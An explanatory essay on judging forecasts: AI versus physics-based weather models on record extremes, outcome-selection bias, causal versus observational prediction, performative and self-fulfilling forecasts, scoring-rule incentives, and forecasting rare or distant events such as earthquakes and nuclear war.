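A learned model might fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data, while the laws of physics hold at any temperature. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested this in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April 2026). For each land grid cell and calendar month, they took the most extreme values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 as the records. They found 162,751 cases in 2020 when the weather broke the records for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind.

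Over the whole year, the learned models GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better at most horizons than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, but a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, did not. On the record-breaking cases, HRES beat all three at almost every horizon. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models' forecasts have something like a ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data.

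Critics replied that this pattern could appear even if the learned models had no ceiling, because the study selected cases by their outcome and compared single-valued forecasts that mean different things.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose a weather pattern brings a high of 30°C nine times in ten and 40°C otherwise, and nobody can tell in advance which it will be. The local record is 38°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 31°C. An alarmist forecasts 40°C every time.

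| Forecast | Average squared error on record-breaking days | Average squared error on all days |
|---|---|---|
| 31°C every time | 81 | 9 |
| 40°C every time | 0 | 90 |

An alarmist who always predicts a record looks perfect when judged only on record-breaking days, because the false alarms aren't counted. The same problem affects probability forecasts. If records occur on 10% of days, an honest forecaster who always gives a 10% chance has a Brier score of 0.81 on record-breaking days, while an alarmist who always says 100% has a perfect score of 0. Over all days, their scores are 0.09 and 0.90. Even a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honesty when an evaluator selects cases by their outcome. In 2017 Sebastian Lerch and colleagues called this the *forecaster's dilemma*, because a forecaster judged publicly only on disasters must choose between honesty and a good reputation.

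Selecting by outcome can also make forecasts appear to have a ceiling. The honest forecast of 31°C is 9 degrees too low on a day that reaches 40°C and 12 degrees too low on a day that reaches 43°C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an ideal forecast of the average will underpredict by more as the evaluator selects more extreme outcomes.

Most single-valued learned models forecast something close to an average because they are trained to minimise squared error. HRES instead describes one way the weather could develop, which may include a record. Wessel and colleagues argue that comparing the two confuses the type of forecast with its quality.

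However, forecasting realistic extremes is not enough to score better on record-breaking days. In the example, a forecaster who predicts 40°C on one day in ten, chosen at random, and 30°C otherwise has an expected squared error of 90 on record-breaking days, slightly worse than the 81 for the honest forecast. To do better on those days, HRES had to either use some information about when records would happen or forecast them too often.

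It seems to have done both. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted hits, misses and false alarms for 2022. All models started from the same data and were scored against the same reference. The April paper's lead author also worked on this one. The table shows the results for heat records, pooled over forecasts from one to ten days ahead.

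| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES missed the fewest heat records but forecast one and a half times as many as occurred. When Biegert and colleagues scored only observed records, HRES generally came first, as in the April paper. With a score that also counts false alarms, it came last at longer horizons. That score has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss. The models contained similar amounts of information about extremes and differed mainly in how much correction their forecasts needed.

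The charge of exaggeration is less convincing for wind, where HRES forecast almost exactly as many records as occurred. It missed 62% of the records that occurred, while each learned model missed over 90%, and it had a smaller share of false alarms than GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Only Aurora had a smaller share, and it forecast very few records.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the dilemma, so they also reported results that count false alarms and results for cases that both models had forecast to break the record. HRES still performed better in both. But in the main comparison, they scored the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 test on a coarser grid, the ranking for heat and cold records two days ahead depended on which of these references they used. All three learned models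 had smaller errors than HRES against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors against the operational estimate. For wind records that happened, HRES had smaller errors in every version.

A temperature forecast that is too mild can still be useful to someone who knows how to correct it, as with the timid rain forecaster's probabilities. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) applied this idea by using the same statistical method to turn each model's single values into probabilities. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records of temperature, pressure, wind and rain at every horizon tested, using 2020 data with ERA5 as the reference.

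These scores measure a model's potential, because the researchers fitted the corrections to the same outcomes they used for scoring. In a further test, they fitted the corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES to data from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2020. The ranking stayed much the same for the most extreme 1% of values, but the loss from not knowing the outcomes generally grew as the thresholds became more extreme.

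### Learned ensembles on record heat

Developers now train some learned models to produce ensembles, so their probabilities can be compared directly with those from physics-based ensembles. Wessel and colleagues compared two such models from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and a statistically corrected version of it, using every land grid cell for 2022. To avoid the dilemma, they set the thresholds from older data and scored every case, including those in which no record was broken.

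| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics-based, raw | baseline | 39–45% |

The learned ensembles beat the raw physics-based one at every horizon up to five days. Their probabilities were also well calibrated. The number of records set was 94% to 97% of the number WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 had forecast, while the raw physics-based ensemble forecast too few. The last column is weaker evidence, because it again includes only cases in which a record was set. The corrected ensemble does well there partly because it forecasts too many records.

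Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles with the physics-based one for the same year, on a coarser grid and up to ten days ahead. Their main score adds up the errors in a forecast's probabilities only for values beyond the record, but it includes every day, so false alarms count too. Measured against ERA5, all four learned ensembles scored better than the physics-based one for heat, by 18% to 34% two days ahead and by 2% to 10% ten days ahead. All four also scored better for cold, and three did for wind. The fourth, a lightweight model called GenCast-mini, was 29% worse than the physics-based ensemble for wind two days ahead.

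For heat far beyond the old record, the learned ensembles' lead at two days rose to between 55% and 62%. They gained mostly by giving fewer false alarms, because the physics-based ensemble forecast such heat about eight times too often. The lead is therefore weaker evidence against a ceiling than its size suggests. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases, some of them probably from the same heatwave, and in those cases WeatherNext 2 did 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble.

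Avoiding false alarms is a skill, and a score based only on the 28 cases would bring back the forecaster's dilemma. But there is little evidence of how well these models predict the most extreme heat. The evidence for extreme cold is better. All four learned ensembles also did better on the 203 cases in which temperatures actually fell far below the old record.

The choice of reference affects ensembles' scores too. Wessel and colleagues found 795,818 heat records in ECMWF's operational estimate of the 2022 weather and 622,799 in ERA5, but only 317,268 in both. Their main results use the operational estimate, on which the developers had fine-tuned both learned models. When scored against ERA5, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight Greenwich time.

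Measurements from 5,778 weather stations largely support the main result. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records at the stations by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. WeatherGen improved it by 7% and 16%. These gains are smaller than those on the grid, but neither model had trained directly on the station data.

### Cyclones, extreme rain and new kinds of weather

The evidence favouring learned models on record heat comes mainly from ensemble forecasts for one year. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether such models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record, since evaluators have fewer cases of these rarer events. Rain is also harder to score, and Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases. The June paper's favourable result for rain used those data. Neither ensemble study tested forecasts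 of wind gusts or how long heatwaves last.

A local record may also not be new to a model trained on data from the whole world. For example, the model may have learned from Madrid's weather how heat that would be unprecedented in London develops. GraphCast may have predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well because storms elsewhere had behaved similarly.

Researchers can test this more directly by removing a type of event from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast such events. Zhang and colleagues cite work on an earlier learned model, FourCastNet, which forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included the strongest storms. This suggests the concern about new extremes is justified for cyclones, even if learned ensembles have so far coped well with record heat.

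## Forecasts when conditions change or people act on them

Weather forecasts don't change the weather, and few people ask a forecaster what would happen if they altered it. But people use forecasts about the economy or a patient's health to decide how to intervene, so a method with an excellent record can still lead to bad decisions.

A barometer is the simplest example. Its needle falls before a storm because low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm. A sailor can learn to forecast storms from the needle without knowing this. But pushing the needle back up does not prevent the storm. Statisticians distinguish two probabilities:

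P(storm | needle low) and P(storm | do(needle low))

If storms follow 40% of low readings but occur on 20% of all days, the probability of a storm is 40% when someone sees a low needle and 20% when someone forces it low. The sailor cannot learn this difference from the record, because nobody touched the needle while the sailor was keeping it. The record could look exactly the same if the needle caused storms.

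The online essay *Forecasts are not enough* applies this point to experts. Someone who has counted Chile's great earthquakes over the past century may forecast the next one better than a geologist who understands the Earth's plates but doesn't know how often those earthquakes happened. A company that sells earthquake insurance should prefer the first person, but anyone who wants to make earthquakes rarer should ask the geologist. As with the exchange-rate models, poor forecasts don't show that the geologist's theory is wrong. But an expert whose theory never improves a forecast needs other evidence for it, such as experiments.

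### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to his own profession's policy advice. Economists fitted large statistical models to past data and used them both to forecast and to simulate the effects of other policies. Lucas accepted that the models were well designed for short-term forecasting, but argued that their success at it had no bearing on their use for choosing policy. People base their decisions partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour and with it the relationships that the models had measured.

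The standard example is the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected when they agreed their wages:

unemployment = 5% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades, inflation fluctuates around 2% and everyone expects 2%. The data then fit a simpler formula, unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × inflation, and anyone who forecasts with it does well. A government that trusts this formula might choose 6% inflation to reduce unemployment to 3%. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country has higher inflation without a lasting fall in unemployment.

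Economists responded by building models from people's preferences and firms' technology, which they hoped no policy would change. *Forecasts are not enough* reports that these models forecast poorly and attribute most changes in wages and prices to unexplained shocks. Lucas's argument explains why another model's better forecasts would not make that model a better guide to policy, but it doesn't show that any particular causal model is right.

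### Google Flu Trends

Relationships can also break down when nobody has changed a policy. In November 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which estimated the level of flu in the United States from people's searches. Its engineers had compared the 50 million most common searches with official figures for the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. An automated procedure ranked the searches by how well they matched, and the engineers used the top 45. On 42 weeks of data not used in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures, and they were available one to two weeks sooner.

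In spring 2009, Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's estimates showed only 3% of the illness above the normal level for the season.

Google revised the model that autumn, but the new version later overestimated flu instead. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that 10.6% of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the true figure was 6.1%. Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Even so, their correlation with the official figures in 2012–13 was about 0.95, because a correlation doesn't fall when every estimate is too high by the same proportion.

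Researchers have proposed several causes:

- The engineers had 50 million searches to choose from and only 1,152 data points to match, so some searches would fit by luck or because they peak in winter. Searches about high school basketball were among the top 100, though not the final 45. A model that partly detected winter would miss an epidemic in spring, and the held-out data, which covered one more ordinary flu season, could not expose this.
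- Google kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and in 2012 it began to offer possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes may have led healthy people to search for flu.
- Alarming news reports may have had the same effect in the winter of 2012–13, but they cannot explain two years of overestimates.
- Olson and colleagues add that later epidemics differed from earlier ones in their timing, their location and the ages of the people affected.

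Google closed Flu Trends in 2015. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that it deserves a better reputation. Official flu figures remain provisional for weeks, so Kandula and Shaman compared Google's errors with those of the provisional figures. Even excluding 2012–13, Google's average squared error was 2.5 times that of the provisional figures. They then corrected each Google estimate with a program that learned from recent estimates and official figures. This removed 44% of the error overall and 80% in 2012–13, and made the estimates more accurate than the provisional figures.

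Because official figures arrived every week, the program could detect that the estimates had drifted and correct them without a theory of why people search for flu. A forecaster cannot repair a method this way when outcomes take ten years to arrive.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

A forecast is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about, and this influence may make the forecast come true or make it fail. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces concern about such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought that any authoritative economic forecast would change what people did and so invalidate itself. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a repeating cycle in which someone fits a model to data and using the model then changes the data.

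Suppose drivers avoid a road when the radio warns of a traffic jam, so that a forecast probability of *f* makes the actual chance of a jam 90% − *f*/2. A forecast of 90% lowers the chance to 45%, which makes the forecast far too high, but a forecast of 60% leads to a chance of exactly 60%. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecast that stays correct after people react to it exists in principle whenever the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

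If the response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which a government orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A forecast of 80% then leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 20% leads to no distancing and many cases. No single probability is correct, but a forecaster can still correctly say that there will be many cases without distancing and few with it.

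Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always possible under a weaker standard. It requires only that a chosen set of statistical tests cannot distinguish the real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable. In a classic example, a sound bank fails because depositors hear that it will fail and withdraw their money. A forecast that the bank would survive could also have come true. Both forecasts would earn a perfect score, but the depositors would much prefer the second.

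### A harmful model with a good record

Doctors use forecasts to decide whom to treat, so a forecast can cause harm that makes it look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that forecasts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and decides to treat only the patients with the better forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment because they die sooner, even though radiotherapy works best on those tumours.

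Suppose the model gives 100 patients with slow tumours a 60% chance of survival and 100 patients with fast tumours a 40% chance. *Discrimination* in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
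| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet both measures of accuracy improve because withholding treatment has made the two groups easier to tell apart. The only warning sign is poor calibration, as only 20% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival survive. If the hospital responds by updating that forecast to 20%, the warning sign disappears and the model will be perfectly calibrated from then on.

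The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose doctors give a preventive drug to patients whose forecast risk of a heart attack is 30%, and the drug halves that risk. The forecasts then look too high, and a hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might withdraw it even though it was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result for a simple case where the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses a single yes-or-no feature. If the model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has made no difference to patients. Either the doctors treated the same people as before, or they changed treatment only for people on whom it had no effect.

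These examples are hypothetical, but doctors do use survival scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients who seem unlikely to benefit. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a further danger. Suppose a hospital denies a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body to anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If the machine improved enough to save such patients, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial of the model, in which doctors are chosen at random to use it.

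### Scoring forecasts that guide a choice

Making a separate forecast for each possible action solves the Covid problem, but it gives forecasters a new reason to lie. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt from earlier work, someone picks whichever of two options, say two projects, has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% and 25%.

An honest forecaster leads the company to the first project and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. A dishonest one says that the first project has only a 20% chance, so the company picks the second. The forecast of 25% for the second project is correct, and the expected score is 0.19. Nobody tests the lie, because the company never tries the first project. The dishonest forecaster gets a better score and perfect calibration, while the company has halved its chance of success.

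Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules fail in general when forecasts influence choices, and they offer two remedies. Depending on how people respond, a false forecast may get the best expected score even for the option they choose.

The first is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, for example with a share of the project's profit. The forecaster then wants the company to choose the better project. But the forecaster would earn as much by forecasting 90% and 10% as by forecasting 50% and 25%, because both pairs lead to the same choice. The company can add a small reward based on a proper score, which gives the forecaster a reason to be honest about the chosen project's chances too. The reward has to be smaller than the difference in value between the projects, so that the forecaster can't earn more by steering the company to the worse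 one.

The second remedy is to score only the calibration error, corrected for luck, so that forecasters gain nothing by steering people towards predictable outcomes. This requires at least two outcomes for every option that people choose. In the example, the honest and dishonest forecasters would both expect an error of zero, so this remedy removes the reward for lying but doesn't penalize it.

The company can penalise the lie only if it sometimes tries the first project. Under a proposal from 2011, it chooses partly at random and divides each score by the probability of the choice it made, so that rare choices count for more. The expected total is then 0.44 for the honest forecaster and 0.53 for the dishonest one (lower is better). However, the company must sometimes pick a project it believes is worse.

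### Three questions about an interest-rate cut

People who want to act on a forecast can easily confuse three questions. Will unemployment rise next year? Will it rise if the central bank cuts interest rates? Would a cut make it rise? The answers can differ because central banks tend to cut rates when they expect the economy to weaken. The table shows how often unemployment rose in 100 imaginary years.

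| | Bank cut rates | Bank did not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble ahead | 18 of 30 years | 8 of 10 years |
| No trouble ahead | 1 of 10 years | 10 of 50 years |
| All years | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The answer to the first question is 37%, since unemployment rose in 37 of the 100 years. The answer to the second is 47.5%, which makes cuts look harmful. But in both troubled and untroubled years, unemployment rose less often when the bank cut rates. If nothing else influenced both the bank and unemployment, always cutting would lower the chance of a rise to 30%, compared with 44% if the bank never cut.

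An evaluator can score the first kind of forecast every year, but the second kind only in years when the bank cuts rates. Prediction markets have to refund the bets in other years. No single year can settle the third kind, because nobody sees the same year both with and without a cut. Researchers can estimate the average effect from a randomised trial, or from other data if they have measured everything that influences both the action and the outcome.

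Alexander describes a way to use AI to get from the second question to the third. The user asks for conditional forecasts with more and more of the background held fixed, as the table does by separating troubled years from untroubled ones. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people but feasible for a machine. The result is a causal forecast only if the conditions include every important common influence, and good scores on conditional questions cannot confirm that they do. A reader of *Forecasts are not enough* objected that a single randomised trial is far simpler.

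AI systems may also be weaker on the second question than their ordinary records suggest. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. Those systems are now out of date, and the institute is preparing a new test.

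For causal questions, the institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like, so they can observe the effect of that decision, which nobody can do with real history. The real world is harder to forecast than a game. Alexander thinks the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting might still be similar in both, but nobody has shown this.

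### When good performance requires a causal model

Someone who keeps doing well while conditions change in many different ways provides much stronger evidence of causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this idea into a theorem. In it, an agent, human or machine, receives some information, makes a decision and gets a payoff. Someone may first change the world, for example by fixing or shifting a variable's value, and the agent knows what the change was. The agent's *regret* is how far its expected payoff falls short of the best possible.

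Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent has zero regret under all such changes and all random mixtures of them, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The only exceptions are rare, finely balanced cases. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, a captain without instruments might stay in port whenever the chance of a storm is above 50%.

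1. Someone tells the captain that they will create a storm with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. The captain starts staying in port when *q* passes 37.5%. The captain must therefore put the ordinary chance of a storm at 20%, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.
2. They repeat the offer after forcing the air pressure low. The captain now switches at about 16.7%, which implies a 40% chance of a storm.
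3. They repeat it after forcing only the barometer's needle low. The captain switches at 37.5% again.

These choices show that the captain treats pressure as a cause of storms and the needle as irrelevant. A captain who had learned only that low needles precede storms would have switched too early in the third case.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good decisions under all these changes. But they point out that an agent cannot always learn such a model. Observations alone usually don't determine which of two related variables causes the other, so a longer record of the same kind doesn't help. The agent needs additional assumptions or data from interventions.

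They conclude that "there is no robust control without 'understanding'". This is understanding in the limited sense that the causal model can in principle be reconstructed from the agent's choices, even if no person has done so. They mention AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes accurately, although one study found that it had not improved understanding of how proteins fold.

The theorem also requires an agent to perform well under a very large set of changes, and one that copes with fewer may know only some of the causes. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the rest of the world, such as the captain's, so it doesn't cover the hospital's decision to withhold radiotherapy. Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended. But a follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), proves that an agent concerned only with immediate results can be optimal without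 learning how its actions change its environment.

A track record can be evidence of causal knowledge, but only about the kinds of change it includes. A thousand correct storm forecasts made by reading a barometer are not evidence about whether moving its needle would prevent a storm. A sailor could learn that from a season in which someone moved the needle at random.

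## Rare and distant events

Some of the events people most want to forecast rarely happen, and others are decades away. A forecaster can therefore build up a long record that includes none of these events.

### What an uneventful record can show

Suppose an event has the same chance *p* of happening every year, independently of other years. The chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest risk that such a record leaves plausible is the one that would produce no events only 5% of the time:

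(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Thirty years without an event rule out only yearly risks above about 10%, and it takes about 3,000 such years to show that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000.

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the risk has been constant, those 81 years rule out a yearly risk above 3.6%, but even that risk would mean a 31% chance of nuclear war each decade. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone can't show that. The risk has probably also varied a great deal, which makes the record even harder to use.

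Comparing two forecasters is just as slow. If one puts the yearly risk at 1% and the other at 0.1%, a century without the event is only about 2.5 times as likely under the second estimate as under the first. In a betting test like the one with the two weather forecasters, the second forecaster would need about 330 years without the event to turn $1 into $20 and so reject the 1% estimate.

A single event can also reverse a ranking. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next ten years, specialists in nuclear proliferation said 5% on average, and other forecasters said 13%. No one did, so the specialists had the better log score over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts, 0.09 against 0.21 (lower is better). If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored 3.21 and the others 2.63.

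### How often and how much

A forecaster who gets the probability of a disaster right may still know little about how much damage it would do. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes yes-or-no predictions from exposures, where the size of the gain or loss varies. Insurers, for example, have to pay for the damage a flood causes, however large.

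Suppose two forecasters agree, correctly, that a city has a 1% chance each year of a flood that costs more than $10 million. They disagree about how quickly larger floods become rarer. One thinks the chance of exceeding a given loss falls with the square of the loss, and the other thinks it falls with the power 1.1. If the power is *a*, the average cost of the floods above $10 million is

$10 million × *a*/(*a* − 1)

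This gives $20 million for the first forecaster and $110 million for the second. Their scores on the yes-or-no question will always be identical. Questions about higher thresholds would distinguish them, but the answer to those questions is almost never "yes". If the second forecaster is right, a flood costing over $1 billion happens about once in 16,000 years, yet such floods account for 63% of the expected cost of all floods above $10 million.

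Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, complains that researchers on decision-making too often treat binary forecasts as a stand-in for real-world payoffs. Someone who pays a lot for flood insurance may seem to overestimate the chance of a flood, when they are actually allowing for how large it could be.

Taleb and other critics later called research on superforecasters a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that it was never meant to measure extreme risks. The tournament's organisers chose questions about events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers expect the benefits of choosing and training forecasters to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though nobody knows how quickly. They accept that it might take centuries to find out who is well calibrated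 about such events.

They also argue that their critics cannot avoid using probabilities. People can imagine catastrophes from almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, and no government can guard against all of them. Choosing which to ignore requires at least a rough judgement of how likely they are. This is a good argument that people need such probabilities, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate them accurately.

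### Pooling places to test earthquake forecasts

Seismologists get more outcomes by pooling data from many places. A damaging earthquake may strike a particular town once in several centuries, but California has a few moderate earthquakes every year. A working group formed in 2001 used this approach to set up a contest called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models, or RELM. *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test*, by Sachs, Lee and colleagues, describes it as the first competition between earthquake forecasts made in advance. The organisers divided a region that included all of California into 7,682 cells, each a tenth of a degree across.

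Entrants had to state how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each cell over five years. The rules specified the source of the earthquake data, how to process it and the proposed scores (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I*, 2013). The test of 17 forecasts began on 1 January 2006. Entrants could use only earlier data, and *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) notes that this effectively removed the worry about overfitting.

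*Evaluating the RELM Test Results* (Turcotte, Holliday and colleagues, 2012) reports that there had been 31 earthquakes to score by the end of 2010. One standard check compares this total with the number a model forecast. If a model forecast 20 and earthquakes were independent, 31 or more would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the model would fail. But one earthquake often sets off others nearby. In 2016, for example, a swarm near Hawthorne, Nevada, produced several qualifying earthquakes in nearly the same place. Such clusters make a total of 31 less surprising and, as with related election races, provide less evidence than the same number of independent events would.

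The forecast that generally did best, by Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson, smoothed a detailed map of past earthquakes, including very small ones. It succeeded by assuming that future earthquakes will happen near past ones, without any theory of how faults break, although *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* (2010) describes successful prediction as a strong sign that scientists understand a system well.

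RELM's successor, the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), runs similar tests elsewhere. *Residual analysis methods for space–time point processes* (2012) lists Japan, New Zealand, Italy, two parts of the western Pacific and the entire globe. In California, seismologists tried to improve on the smoothed map by multiplying it by other models' forecasts. Some of the 16 resulting hybrids beat the map significantly on past earthquakes. CSEP then tested them on the 40 qualifying earthquakes of 2011 to 2020, and none was significantly better than the map. Most of the models also failed to describe where the earthquakes happened. With only 40 earthquakes, the test could have missed a modest real improvement, but the hybrids' success on past earthquakes was a poor guide to how they would do on new ones.

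Pooling works only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter. Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each extra unit of magnitude, so 31 earthquakes above magnitude 4.95 in five years suggest one above 7.95 roughly every 160 years. A few dozen moderate earthquakes is too little evidence to test whether great earthquakes happen where small ones are common, though that is a reasonable expectation. Forecasts of a nuclear war or a worldwide pandemic can't be pooled across places, because there is only one world to observe.

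### Why most old forecasts cannot be scored

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, which Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2019, examines past forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He reports that he could learn little from them, mainly because most cannot be scored properly.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others are precise but hard to check. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. The researchers who checked this found two sources, but neither had a figure for exactly that year.

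A few old forecasts are easy to check. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000, and the actual figure was about 370. But forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so nobody can calculate their calibration, and there was usually no baseline forecast to compare with theirs. Muehlhauser found that nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises seemed to have checked the results.

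Muehlhauser commissioned a study of more than 400 old forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A forecast from 1975 described the antennas that space-communication stations would have in 1985. The description was already true in 1972, so the study counted the forecast as wrong by 13 years. He advises against drawing major conclusions from the results.

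Tetlock's study of political experts used precise questions and stated probabilities, but its "long-term" forecasts were mostly for three to five years ahead. The experts' calibration error was 0.026 on these forecasts, up from 0.023 on forecasts for one or two years, and their resolution was 0.021, down from 0.027. Tetlock has described accuracy as declining "toward chance" five years out, but Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than he had expected from that description.

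### Forecasts over 25 years

The last of the 25-year forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 came due in 2022. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with average Brier scores of 0.034 for specialists and 0.057 for the others. Specialists were no better than the others at predicting border changes and secessions, where the scores were 0.097 and 0.092.

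Raising more alarms does not fully explain the specialists' success on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. They also beat a baseline that used the true frequency of such changes, which nobody could have known in advance.

But only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, made the change. The scale offered nothing between 0 and 10%, so forecasters had to round, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers had also picked outcomes that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. When they extended a curve fitted to the scores, it suggested that the specialists would still beat a constant forecast of 50% after 100 years. That is a very low standard, because someone who always answered "no" would have scored about 0.12 on the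 25-year nuclear questions, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Early indicators

Evaluators who can't wait to see whether a catastrophe happens have tried alternatives, such as scoring forecasts of events that might lead to one. For a war between China and the United States, these could include small naval clashes in the South China Sea, which happen often enough to be scored in a forecasting tournament.

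Such questions measure skill at forecasting the indicators. The chance of the war also depends on how often a clash leads to war, which the tournament does not test. Two forecasters might both give a clash a 30% chance, while one thinks that 1 clash in 100 leads to war and the other thinks 1 in 10,000. They would get the same score despite a hundredfold disagreement about the risk from clashes. An estimate of how often an indicator leads to catastrophe has to come from a causal model or from history, which contains few examples.

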